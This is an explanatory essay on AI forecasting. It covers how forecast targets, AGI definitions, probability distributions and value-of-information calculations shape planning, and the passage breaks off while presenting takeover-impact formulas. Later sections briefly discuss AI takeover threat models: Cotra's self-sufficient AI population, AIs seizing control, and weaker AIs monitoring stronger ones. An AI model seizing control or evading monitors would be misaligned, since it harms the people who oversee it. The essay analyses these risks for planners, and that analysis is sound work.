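# How the Choice of Forecast Target Shapes AI Strategy

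## What AI forecasts predict, and when a forecast changes a decision

AI forecasters estimate how artificial intelligence will develop and what will follow from it. Governments, companies and research funders use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Much of the public discussion is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work, though definitions differ. But people also forecast how much computing power developers will put into a model, what score a model will get on a given test, how many firms will use AI and how that will affect jobs. The event or quantity being forecast is called the *forecast target*. Forecasters who agree on the facts about the technology can still give planners opposite advice because they have different targets in mind.

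A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, makes this point with almost exactly the same pair. The scientist is predicting when a certain kind of machine will exist, and the economist is predicting when employment statistics will change. A lot has to happen in between, and it could easily take fifteen years.

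Part of the delay comes from cost. Second Thoughts' *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, a 2023 blog post, considers a case in which the first AGI costs $1,000 an hour to run, too expensive for most jobs. At the time, chip performance per dollar was improving by about 27 percent a year, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every nine months. Together, these trends cut running costs about tenfold every two years, so an AGI that cost $1,000 an hour in 2030 would cost $1 an hour in 2036. Widespread use would also require enough chips to run millions of copies, a system reliable enough to deal with customers unsupervised, and regulatory approval. Adoption could be slow too, since some of the industries that would buy it still relied on fax machines in 2023. Electricity took even longer to spread its benefits. According to the histories that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity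 gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

This makes the pair of forecasts consistent, but not necessarily likely. Sarma and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the comparison with electricity, because software spreads almost instantly through the cloud, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Anyone who believes that last point should reject the combination "AGI in 2030, jobs in 2045". They would then disagree with the economist about the length of the gap between AGI and its effect on jobs, which neither headline forecast mentions.

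*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI professionals, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents read three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030 and assigned them probabilities adding up to 100%. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios covered only AI's capabilities, and respondents were told that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use.

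The 69 economists in the final sample gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Their median forecast for American economic growth was nonetheless 2.5 percent a year, compared with a recent 2.4 percent. They expected labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, to fall from 62.6 percent to 61 percent by 2030, roughly the decline that demographic change would cause anyway. Their most common explanation for why such capable technology would add so little growth was that it would spread slowly and unevenly.

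Karger and colleagues describe forecasts of this kind as joint forecasts, partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about how far it will spread through the economy. Their scenarios let a reader separate the two. The economists may well have been too cautious about capability. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, with superforecasters and the general public furthest behind. If the rapid scenario were certain, the economists' median growth rate for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5 percent to 3.5 percent, and participation in 2050 would drop from 58.3 percent to 55 percent. Those are large changes, though the United States has seen growth and participation at such levels before. When Karger and colleagues broke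 down the disagreement among experts, they found that most of it came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would come, so a better AGI date would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

### From inputs to societal transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. *Capability existence* begins when an AI system first has a given capability, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* is when the capability has become part of widely used products or workflows but has not yet had broad effects on society. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

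Inputs (chips, energy and money) come before all of this. Some frameworks even define AGI by an input, such as a threshold of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Sarma and colleagues leave such definitions out of their core framework. They grant that inputs may be easier than capabilities to observe and to write into a rule, but they object that the same inputs do not always produce the same capability, that a threshold encourages developers to game it, and that the key figures are often proprietary. These are good reasons not to define AGI as a quantity of compute. Inputs still belong at the start of the chain, because a family of forecasting models projects hardware and spending first and derives an AGI date from them.

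The further along the chain a target lies, the more it depends on things other than AI. Whether a capability will exist depends mostly on research, while societal transformation also depends on regulators, managers, voters and the business cycle. But the later stages are easier to observe. National statistics will eventually show any fall in employment, though people will argue about the cause. It is harder to tell whether a capability exists, because a company may hold back its best system for legal or strategic reasons, and even evaluators with full access may struggle to establish a broad capability from tests of narrow tasks.

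Some consequences could come before the end of the chain. Second Thoughts points out that a few expert-level AIs in one laboratory might be enough for someone to design a bioweapon, provided they understood the practical side of synthesis and distribution. Transforming the economy would take many millions of copies, probably with robot bodies. Forecasting when AI will speed up its own development requires knowing how many virtual researchers that takes and how good they have to be. The post recommends forecasting the whole rollout instead of a single date for AGI. That seems right, though it is much more work and almost nobody does it.

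Planners also need to assess *institutional readiness*, the ability of governments, firms and other bodies to respond in time to a given AI capability. Readiness is not a stage on the chain, because the stages describe a technology and its effects. Two countries can differ enormously in their readiness for the same model. Readiness can also fall without any change in the institutions, because faster technological progress leaves them less time to respond. Sarma and colleagues give the example of labour policy. A government can wait for displacement to appear in the data before it pays out support, but it takes years of legislative and administrative work to fund better unemployment insurance, create places in retraining programmes and set up portable benefits. A ministry therefore needs to estimate how long its own response would take, as well as the year of displacement.

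### Turning a target into a test

Words like "AGI" and "transformation" are too vague to forecast without a definition. Lee (2026) discusses a recent example in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"). The State of AI Report, an annual review whose author grades the previous year's predictions, ended its 2026 list with "AGI 2027" and did not define it. The grading is usually fairly strict. Of the previous year's ten predictions, two counted as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and a prediction with several conditions had to meet all of them to count as correct. Lee objects that "AGI 2027" has no conditions to meet. Two people could look at the same systems at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether the prediction was correct.

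The remedy is to replace the vague target with an *operationalization*, a measurable test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a careful one for AGI. It reports on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The question resolves as "yes" if more than half of the panellists agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

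Each of these clauses changes what is being forecast. Even a very capable system doesn't count if a company keeps it to itself, and neither does a laboratory system that costs $1,000 an hour to run. "AGI" in this survey therefore falls somewhere between capability existence and deployment, and a forecaster who has the first laboratory demonstration in mind should give an earlier date. The majority rule may push the survey's date later still, because panellists may take a while to agree that AGI has already arrived.

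Rules that rest on a panel's opinion can also confuse the people who report the answers. An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The answer forecasts a vote share but is easy to mistake for a probability. Someone who is sure that 70 percent of the panel will vote "slow" would put the chance of a "slow" majority close to 100 percent. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected to the question's framing, and the institute revised the post and the report behind it.

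A clear test can still fail to measure what it is meant to. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the definition of AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, on these grounds. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI that could do remote office jobs or help with scientific research might not meet it. But it doesn't require pursuing goals over long periods or having new scientific ideas, so another AI could meet it while being unable to do most remote jobs. Someone using the forecast to plan for the automation of office work could therefore expect it too late or too early.

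A shared test shows how much forecasters still disagree once they all mean the same thing. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a target named the Automated Coder, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is concrete, but no company is likely to face that exact choice, and outsiders may have to guess what it would choose. In the update, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again in a later update.) The two work closely together and used the same definition, but their medians were still two years apart. Sarma and colleagues find that, across the field, different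 definitions explain some of the disagreement about timelines, but people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### Why a forecast is a distribution

Even with a clear test, nobody knows the year in which something will happen, so a forecast spreads probability over many years. In forecasting, the word *timeline* properly refers to that whole distribution. Reducing it to one year discards most of what a planner needs, and there is more than one way to choose that year.

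Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their *modal* (single most likely) year, and that their medians were somewhat later. In a hypothetical forecast, AGI might have a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 13 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030 and a little less in each year after that. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is only 49 percent, and the median falls in 2031. Under this forecast, a reader who plans for AGI to arrive in 2027 is planning for an event with a 15 percent probability.

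A median year can also mislead if it is reported without its condition. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The summary "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits that condition. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. This calculation is rough, because the survey figures are medians across many people. By this estimate, the chance reaches 50 percent in the later 2050s.

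Planners usually need to know the probability that an event will happen before some deadline. An organization that needs six years to build a response, for example, needs to know the chance that the event will happen within six years. Two forecasts with the same median of 2050 might put that chance at 3 percent and 20 percent, so the median alone is not enough to determine it.

The same is true of targets that are amounts rather than dates. In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, the economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 percent, but the median economist's range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, was 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues also pooled the individual forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 under that scenario, and the range was about 45 to 65 percent. The top of that range is above today's level, while the bottom would mean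 tens of millions of people out of the workforce, which has no precedent. A treasury that budgets for 55 percent, the middle of the range, is not prepared for either end.

### When knowing the answer changes the choice

A forecast matters to a decision only if some possible answer would change the choice. Even a forecast that is clearly defined, expressed as a proper probability distribution and accurate can be useless to a particular planner. For example, if a ministry would do the same thing whether AGI came in 2030 or 2060, it has no use for a forecast of the date.

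Decision theory has a measure for this. The *value of information* about a target is the expected result of choosing after learning the target, minus the expected result of the best choice made without it. In symbols, with *X* for the target and *a* for the available actions:

Value of information = E over *X* [ max over *a* of E(result | *a*, *X*) ] − max over *a* of E(result | *a*)

The first term is the average result when the planner learns the answer before choosing the best action, weighted by how likely each answer is. The second is the expected result of the best single action chosen now, without the answer. The difference cannot be negative, because a planner who learns something unhelpful can keep the original choice. When results are costs, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost, and the value of information is the expected saving.

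In this invented example, a labour ministry and a biosecurity agency each face a possible loss of 40. Each can prepare, which costs 13 and fully prevents the loss, or wait, which costs nothing unless the loss occurs. Preparing makes sense when the probability of the loss is above 13/40, or 0.325.

The ministry is deciding whether to prepare for mass displacement of workers. Preparing costs 13, and displacement costs 40 if the ministry hasn't prepared. The ministry puts the probability of AGI by 2030 at 0.5. It puts the probability of displacement at 0.3 with AGI and 0.2 without it, since other things can also put people out of work and AGI might take a long time to reach employers. The overall probability of displacement is therefore 0.25, which gives waiting an expected cost of 10, so the ministry waits. Knowing for certain whether AGI will arrive by 2030 has a value of 0, because waiting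 has an expected cost of 12 if it will and 8 if it won't, both still less than 13. Knowing whether displacement itself will occur has a value of 6.75, because the ministry would pay the 13 only in the quarter of cases where it will, reducing the expected cost from 10 to 3.25.

A biosecurity agency is worried about an attack that a dangerous AI capability would make possible. It gives the capability a 0.4 probability of existing. The probability of harm is 0.6 if the capability exists and 0.05 if it does not, or 0.27 overall. Waiting has an expected loss of 10.8, and the agency would wait if it had to choose now. If it learns that the capability will exist, the expected loss is 24 from waiting and 13 from preparing, so it prepares. If it learns that the capability will not exist, it waits, with an expected loss of 2. The average expected loss is then 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.4, so learning whether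 the capability will exist is worth 10.8 − 6.4 = 4.4 to the agency.

| | Labour ministry | Biosecurity agency |
|---|---|---|
| Technical target | AGI by 2030 | Dangerous capability exists |
| Probability of the target | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the loss, with / without the target | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.05 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 10 | 10.8 |
| The same, once the target is known to be true / false | 12 / 8 | 24 / 2 |
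| Value of knowing the technical target | 0 | 4.4 |
| Value of knowing whether the loss will occur | 6.75 | 7.29 |

The two bodies have the same costs and almost the same expected loss from waiting, but they differ in how much the technical target changes the probability of loss. For the agency, the existence of the capability raises the probability of harm twelvefold, from far below the 0.325 threshold to far above it. For the ministry, AGI raises the probability of displacement from 0.2 to 0.3, which is still below the threshold. The agency should prepare once it thinks the capability is more than 50 percent likely, so revising a forecast from 40 to 45 percent would not change its decision, but revising it to 60 percent would. The same calculation for the ministry gives 125 percent, so no forecast of AGI, however confident, would be enough to justify preparing.

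A different ministry could reasonably use different numbers. Someone who expects rapid adoption might say that AGI would make displacement 60 percent likely. The ministry would then prepare by default, and knowing the AGI date would be worth 2.5, because the ministry could avoid preparing needlessly if AGI was not coming. The earlier result of zero therefore depends on a belief about diffusion, which divided the experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues. It depends much less on the cost of preparing. With the original probabilities, a cost between 8 and 12 would make the ministry's choice depend on AGI, but the date would be worth at most 1, at a cost of 10. The date's worth also depends on values, because two bodies that accept the same forecast but weigh the loss differently have different thresholds, and the forecast may change one body's decision but not the other's.

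Some real choices resemble the ministry's. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should build technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, and that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little operational difference to decisionmakers. If that is right, a more precise date wouldn't change the decision to start preparing, though it could change how fast governments should move. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, governments would have to do much of this preparation far faster, or events might overtake it.

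Real forecasts only shift probabilities, so 6.75 and 4.4 are upper limits on what a forecast of each target could be worth. The example also assumes that the answer arrives in time and that preparation works at once, and timing may matter more. The ministry saves 6.75 only if it learns about displacement while it can still prepare. If it relies on employment statistics, the loss will have begun by the time it finds out. If retraining programmes take four years to set up, even a correct forecast made three years ahead comes too late to prevent all of the loss.

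## The arrival date of AGI: different definitions, different events

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the two men as examples of short and long timelines. They disagree about the speed of progress, but they are also forecasting different events, since an AI could be smarter than almost everyone for years before all remote work was automated. Forecasters call at least six different events AGI or use them as proxies for it.

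### What would be true on the day

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Such a system could in principle do more than half of what people get paid for, but the charter doesn't specify how to measure that share. If wages measure value, an AI that did only desk work might qualify in a country of banks and consultancies but not in one of farms and mines. *AGI*, a collection of definitions from the evaluation organisation METR, avoids this problem by limiting METR's own definition to "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that last months. It also lists a purely financial definition, an AI that generates $100 billion in profits. A company with a popular chatbot and no serious competitor might reach that figure with an AI that couldn't do most jobs, while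 a price war might keep a company with a far better AI from reaching it.

AI researchers have usually given dates for a stricter milestone, when machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. Physical tasks such as wiring a house count, so an AI that can do only desk work would not qualify. The milestone doesn't require anyone to be using the machines, so shops, hospitals and building sites could have the same staff on the day it is reached as on the day before.

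The AI Futures Project forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't require a robot body or limit the AI's price. The $1,000-an-hour AGI in Second Thoughts could be a TED-AI and still cost more than people at most tasks. When the first TED-AI arrives, one company has the equivalent of some of the world's best scientists, lawyers and programmers, though perhaps not enough chips to run many copies.

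Full automation of AI research is a narrower event. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls its version the Superhuman AI Researcher. It arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system might be a poor doctor or lawyer, in which case it would not be a TED-AI. People outside the company might notice nothing at first, but the company's progress would no longer depend on human researchers, so many forecasters expect this event to lead to the others.

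AGI may not arrive on any particular day. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that participants expected AI to speed up programming first, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and eventually run complete research cycles by itself. All but two participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, as if it would follow naturally. They differed widely on when it would come and how fast it would be.

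Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, prefers to forecast a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died suddenly. The AIs would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings, and they would eventually have to invent replacements for whatever ran out. This target depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could do every task but people still built and maintained the power stations, the AIs might not survive long if those people were gone. Conversely, an AI population could sustain itself for centuries and still fail the test of doing every task better than people, because it is worse at nursing or comedy. In early 2026, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

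Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She doesn't treat it as a deadline for safety work, since AIs might seize control while still relying on people for physical labour.

*Transformative AI* is defined by its effect on the world. Sarma and colleagues explain that the original definition required a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which forecasters often translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord uses the term more loosely, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. A system that was brilliant at science but useless at most jobs might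 double the rate of progress without satisfying OpenAI's charter, and a TED-AI might not transform the world if its developer kept it locked away.

### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

Two events that sound almost the same can have very different forecast dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The team invited around 20,000 people and about 15 percent took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation did not mention risk, which should have limited how many people joined because they were worried about AI.

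The team asked 1,714 respondents about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate, randomly chosen group of 774 answered a question about the *full automation of labour*, which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation becomes fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The team told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

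Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These are the years in which the averages reach 50 percent, along with results from two earlier editions of the survey:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

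Full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every task in every occupation, yet the forecasts put it later. It could even come sooner, because some tasks aren't part of any occupation. The question also required only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, so on a literal reading full automation might happen before anyone had built most of them.

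Sarma and colleagues make the gap between HLMI and full automation of labour seem more natural than it is. They describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instruction about feasibility rules out. Grace and colleagues asked about every task, but in one passage Sarma and colleagues also attach an older definition of HLMI to the survey, under which machines need only do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Decades might well separate that milestone from full automation, because matching a typical person in most professions is much easier than beating everyone at everything.

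"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" says that the cause of the 69-year gap between its HLMI and full automation forecasts is unknown. One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Someone who expected a war or a pandemic to set research back would give a later date for full automation, but they would have to expect a lot of disruption to add 69 years.

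The preceding questions may matter more. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. After giving a very late year for that occupation, they could hardly give an earlier one for all occupations. The HLMI group had instead been thinking about individual tasks, such as folding laundry, most of which researchers expected AI to manage within ten years. The word "task" may also suggest something short and well specified, while "occupation" suggests responsibility, physical work and an employer who has to agree to the change. Some respondents may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instruction to consider only when it would be feasible.

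The survey gives direct evidence that wording strongly affects people's forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a certain probability, and the other half gave its probability by a certain year. The two wordings should produce the same forecast, but the 50 percent point for HLMI was 17 years away in one group and 34 years away in the other.

The 2116 date also relies heavily on the fitted curves. Respondents who gave probabilities usually gave them for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but 2116 was 93 years ahead. Suppose someone gives full automation a 30 percent chance within 50 years. If the chance is the same each year, which is the simplest case of the curves that Grace and colleagues used, the 50 percent point is 97 years away. If the person says 40 percent instead, it is 68 years away, almost thirty years sooner.

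Some evidence favors the earlier date. Respondents also estimated what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At a constant pace, the median estimate implies reaching human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI. Still, the claim that "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047" relies on one of two nearly equivalent questions, and the answers to the other support a date after this century.

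Both answers are also old. AI Impacts ran another edition of the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 figures as the latest from a large expert survey. Since Todd found that AI experts underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026, many of the respondents would probably give earlier dates today.

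HLMI also has a third meaning. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and reports that participants in its previous forecasting survey gave a median of 2030. That survey asked different people, at a later date, about a milestone that is easier to reach, so the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 does not measure how much forecasters changed their views.

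### How Metaculus settles the question

Metaculus tries to avoid ambiguity about what counts as AGI by using concrete criteria to resolve its questions. But it has separate criteria for a weak and a strong version of AGI, and an AI that met the first set might not meet the second, so planners still need to check which question a date belongs to.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They suspect that concrete criteria make such dates earlier than those from surveys, because a narrow target is easier to reach than a broad one. The robotics requirement that 80,000 Hours criticized has the opposite effect, making the date later. The change in the median is more informative than the date itself, because forecasters were predicting much the same event each year.

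### How the dates of the AI 2027 authors moved

The *AI 2027* forecasters publish dates for so many milestones that a reader can easily mistake a change of milestone for a change of view. The year 2027 was once Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs, according to Ord, but his median had moved later by the time the scenario came out. After news articles reported on a new set of forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct misunderstandings, explaining that their medians had moved gradually.

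Each column in this table follows one milestone, so a change down a column is a change of view. Dates are medians unless the table gives a probability.

| Forecast made | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | – | – | Lifland 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | Lifland 2035 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | – | Lifland early 2035 |
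| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – | Both about 1.5 years sooner |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Kokotajlo end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | – | All authors 2027 | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

Lifland's dates became later during 2025, as the group corrected its forecasting model and then built a new one. In 2026 all the dates moved earlier, and the largest change came in November. Kokotajlo's April forecast of mid-2028 and his November forecast of 2027 are about a year apart, but the first is for the automation of software engineering and the second is for the automation of research, which also includes choosing what to investigate. His date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from the end of 2028 to some time in 2027 in less than three months. Lifland's forecast for TED-AI, which had a median of 2035 in January, changed even more.

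The November revision was mostly a response to new evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would have been unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the new estimate, the median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They call their analysis of why the model had been wrong highly preliminary, and the revision depends heavily on one estimate, with a wide range, for one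 company.

The group has also changed how it measures a milestone. Its original model forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder from the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to estimate the factor *u* by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that *u* − 1 grows exponentially, and they extend the trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder. Such a revision can move the forecast date even if there is no news about AI and the milestone stays the same.

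The dates also depend on how fast developers choose to go. In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The November post also calls for an industry-wide pause, or at least a slower pace. If companies took that advice and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in 2027, that would not make the forecast wrong.

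Whether the world is on schedule for *AI 2027* depends on the target being measured. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The slower pace of the quantitative measures could reassure a planner, but the acceleration matters more to anyone worried about AI that improves itself.

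### Is AGI too vague to forecast?

AGI has many definitions, and some people already apply the term to existing systems. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current AI should count as AGI, and the policy writer Dean Ball has said much the same of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra disagreed with Ball, noting that the model couldn't yet do things like run a profitable vending machine. But she doesn't find the dispute very interesting, and she tries to avoid the term. In her view, dry phrases like "cognitive tasks" let people agree on a sentence while expecting completely different futures. Many people who think AGI is already here would find her ten-year forecast of a self-sufficient AI population crazy, and she wants forecast targets that make such disagreements explicit.

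Ord answers the charge of vagueness with a story about hikers who see from far off that a mountain rises through a layer of cloud. They plan to rope themselves together for the climb through the cloud, and they bring cameras for the view from above. The mist thickens so gradually that nobody can tell when they have entered the cloud, but they were still right to bring the rope. In the story, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is the clear air above it. Both ideas are useful for planning from a distance but much less useful near the boundary. Ord would set a higher bar for AGI than the piece in *Nature* did, but he accepts that it is already debatable whether we are in the cloud.

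The spread between definitions of AGI matters little if it is small compared with the time remaining. Someone who expected AGI in forty years could ignore a ten-year spread. But at the end of 2026, an agency that wants to be ready "before AGI" has about a year if it means the Superhuman AI Researcher of Lifland and colleagues, and about twelve if it means transformative AI and accepts Ord's median. Some of that difference is disagreement between forecasters, but a single forecaster's dates would also depend on the definition. Ord's three examples of dramatic change could occur years apart: AI that could take over if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Sarma and colleagues mention crisis exercises in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with their definition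 of AGI.

A vague concept of AGI is good enough for some decisions. Ord's advice to prepare for both early and late arrival doesn't depend on a precise definition, and neither does a student's choice between a long doctorate and a job now. But an agency that has to decide what to finish by next year needs something more specific. It would do better to follow Cotra's method of starting from the consequence that prompted the forecast and describing the capability that would produce it. For a biosecurity agency, that capability might be guiding a beginner through making a pathogen, and for a labour ministry, doing a clerk's whole job for less than a clerk's wage.

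It is also hard to say exactly when a more concrete target has been met. Cotra expects a period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are everywhere, people still do odd jobs across the supply chain, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage alone. But with a concrete target, people know what to look for beforehand. Cotra argues that an AI that tried to take over the world would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people can watch for those steps now.

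## What planners conclude from an arrival date

The date of AGI matters most to people whose plans take years to produce results. A foundation can spend its money on AI safety now, or invest it and spend more later. An experienced researcher can work on the problem directly or train students who will be ready to work on it in five years. A policy group can build relationships with today's leading AI companies or help set up an international institution. Setting up the institution might take a decade, and by then other companies may be in the lead.

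Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives more examples. If AGI is decades away, it makes sense to recruit school pupils, support candidates for state office who may later hold national office, and help an AI safety community grow in China. Those efforts will come too late if AGI is a year or two away, and detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are then worth more. Shares in today's leading AI companies also suit a donor who expects AGI soon, because over a longer period rivals could overtake those companies or their valuations could crash. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* also sorts policy work by timeline. Work inside AI companies can matter even if very little time is left. American government policy matters on almost any timeline, while policy in China and the middle powers matters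 more if AGI comes later.

### The usual argument for planning around early arrival

Some people who work on AI risk plan for early arrival even though they think a later date is more likely. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. Early arrival would be more dangerous, because developers and governments would have had less time to prepare.
3. Early arrival is also more neglected. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each of them makes a bigger difference.
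4. Effort should therefore go to plans that pay off if AGI arrives soon.

The first premise can be quite weak. If the second and third are strong enough, a 20 percent chance of early arrival might justify the conclusion. But a more dangerous scenario is not necessarily a better one to work on. The danger could be high because nothing useful can be done in the time available, and a neglected problem offers easy gains only to people who can get to it before the deadline.

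The second premise can also lead to the opposite plan, depending on how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. Delaney points out that someone who thinks it is unlikely will find most of the remaining danger in scenarios where AGI comes unusually early, and should concentrate on those. Someone who thinks it is very likely may expect humanity to survive only if AGI comes late, and might do more good by preparing for that case, where extra effort has some chance of preventing a catastrophe.

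### How much is an early success worth?

MacAskill and Taylor accept that early arrival is probably more dangerous. Developers hope to use weaker AIs that they trust to monitor stronger ones, and this works less well if capabilities jump quickly. They also note that early arrival could be safer in one way, because current models learn a lot about human values from human text and whatever replaces them might not. But they object that the usual argument ignores what happens after a takeover is averted.

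They use the word *leverage* for the expected impact of a strategy if AGI arrives at a given time. Leverage leaves out how likely that time is, so a planner has to multiply by the probability afterwards. They divide it into two kinds of impact:

Takeover impact = reduction in the probability of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × probability of avoiding a takeover

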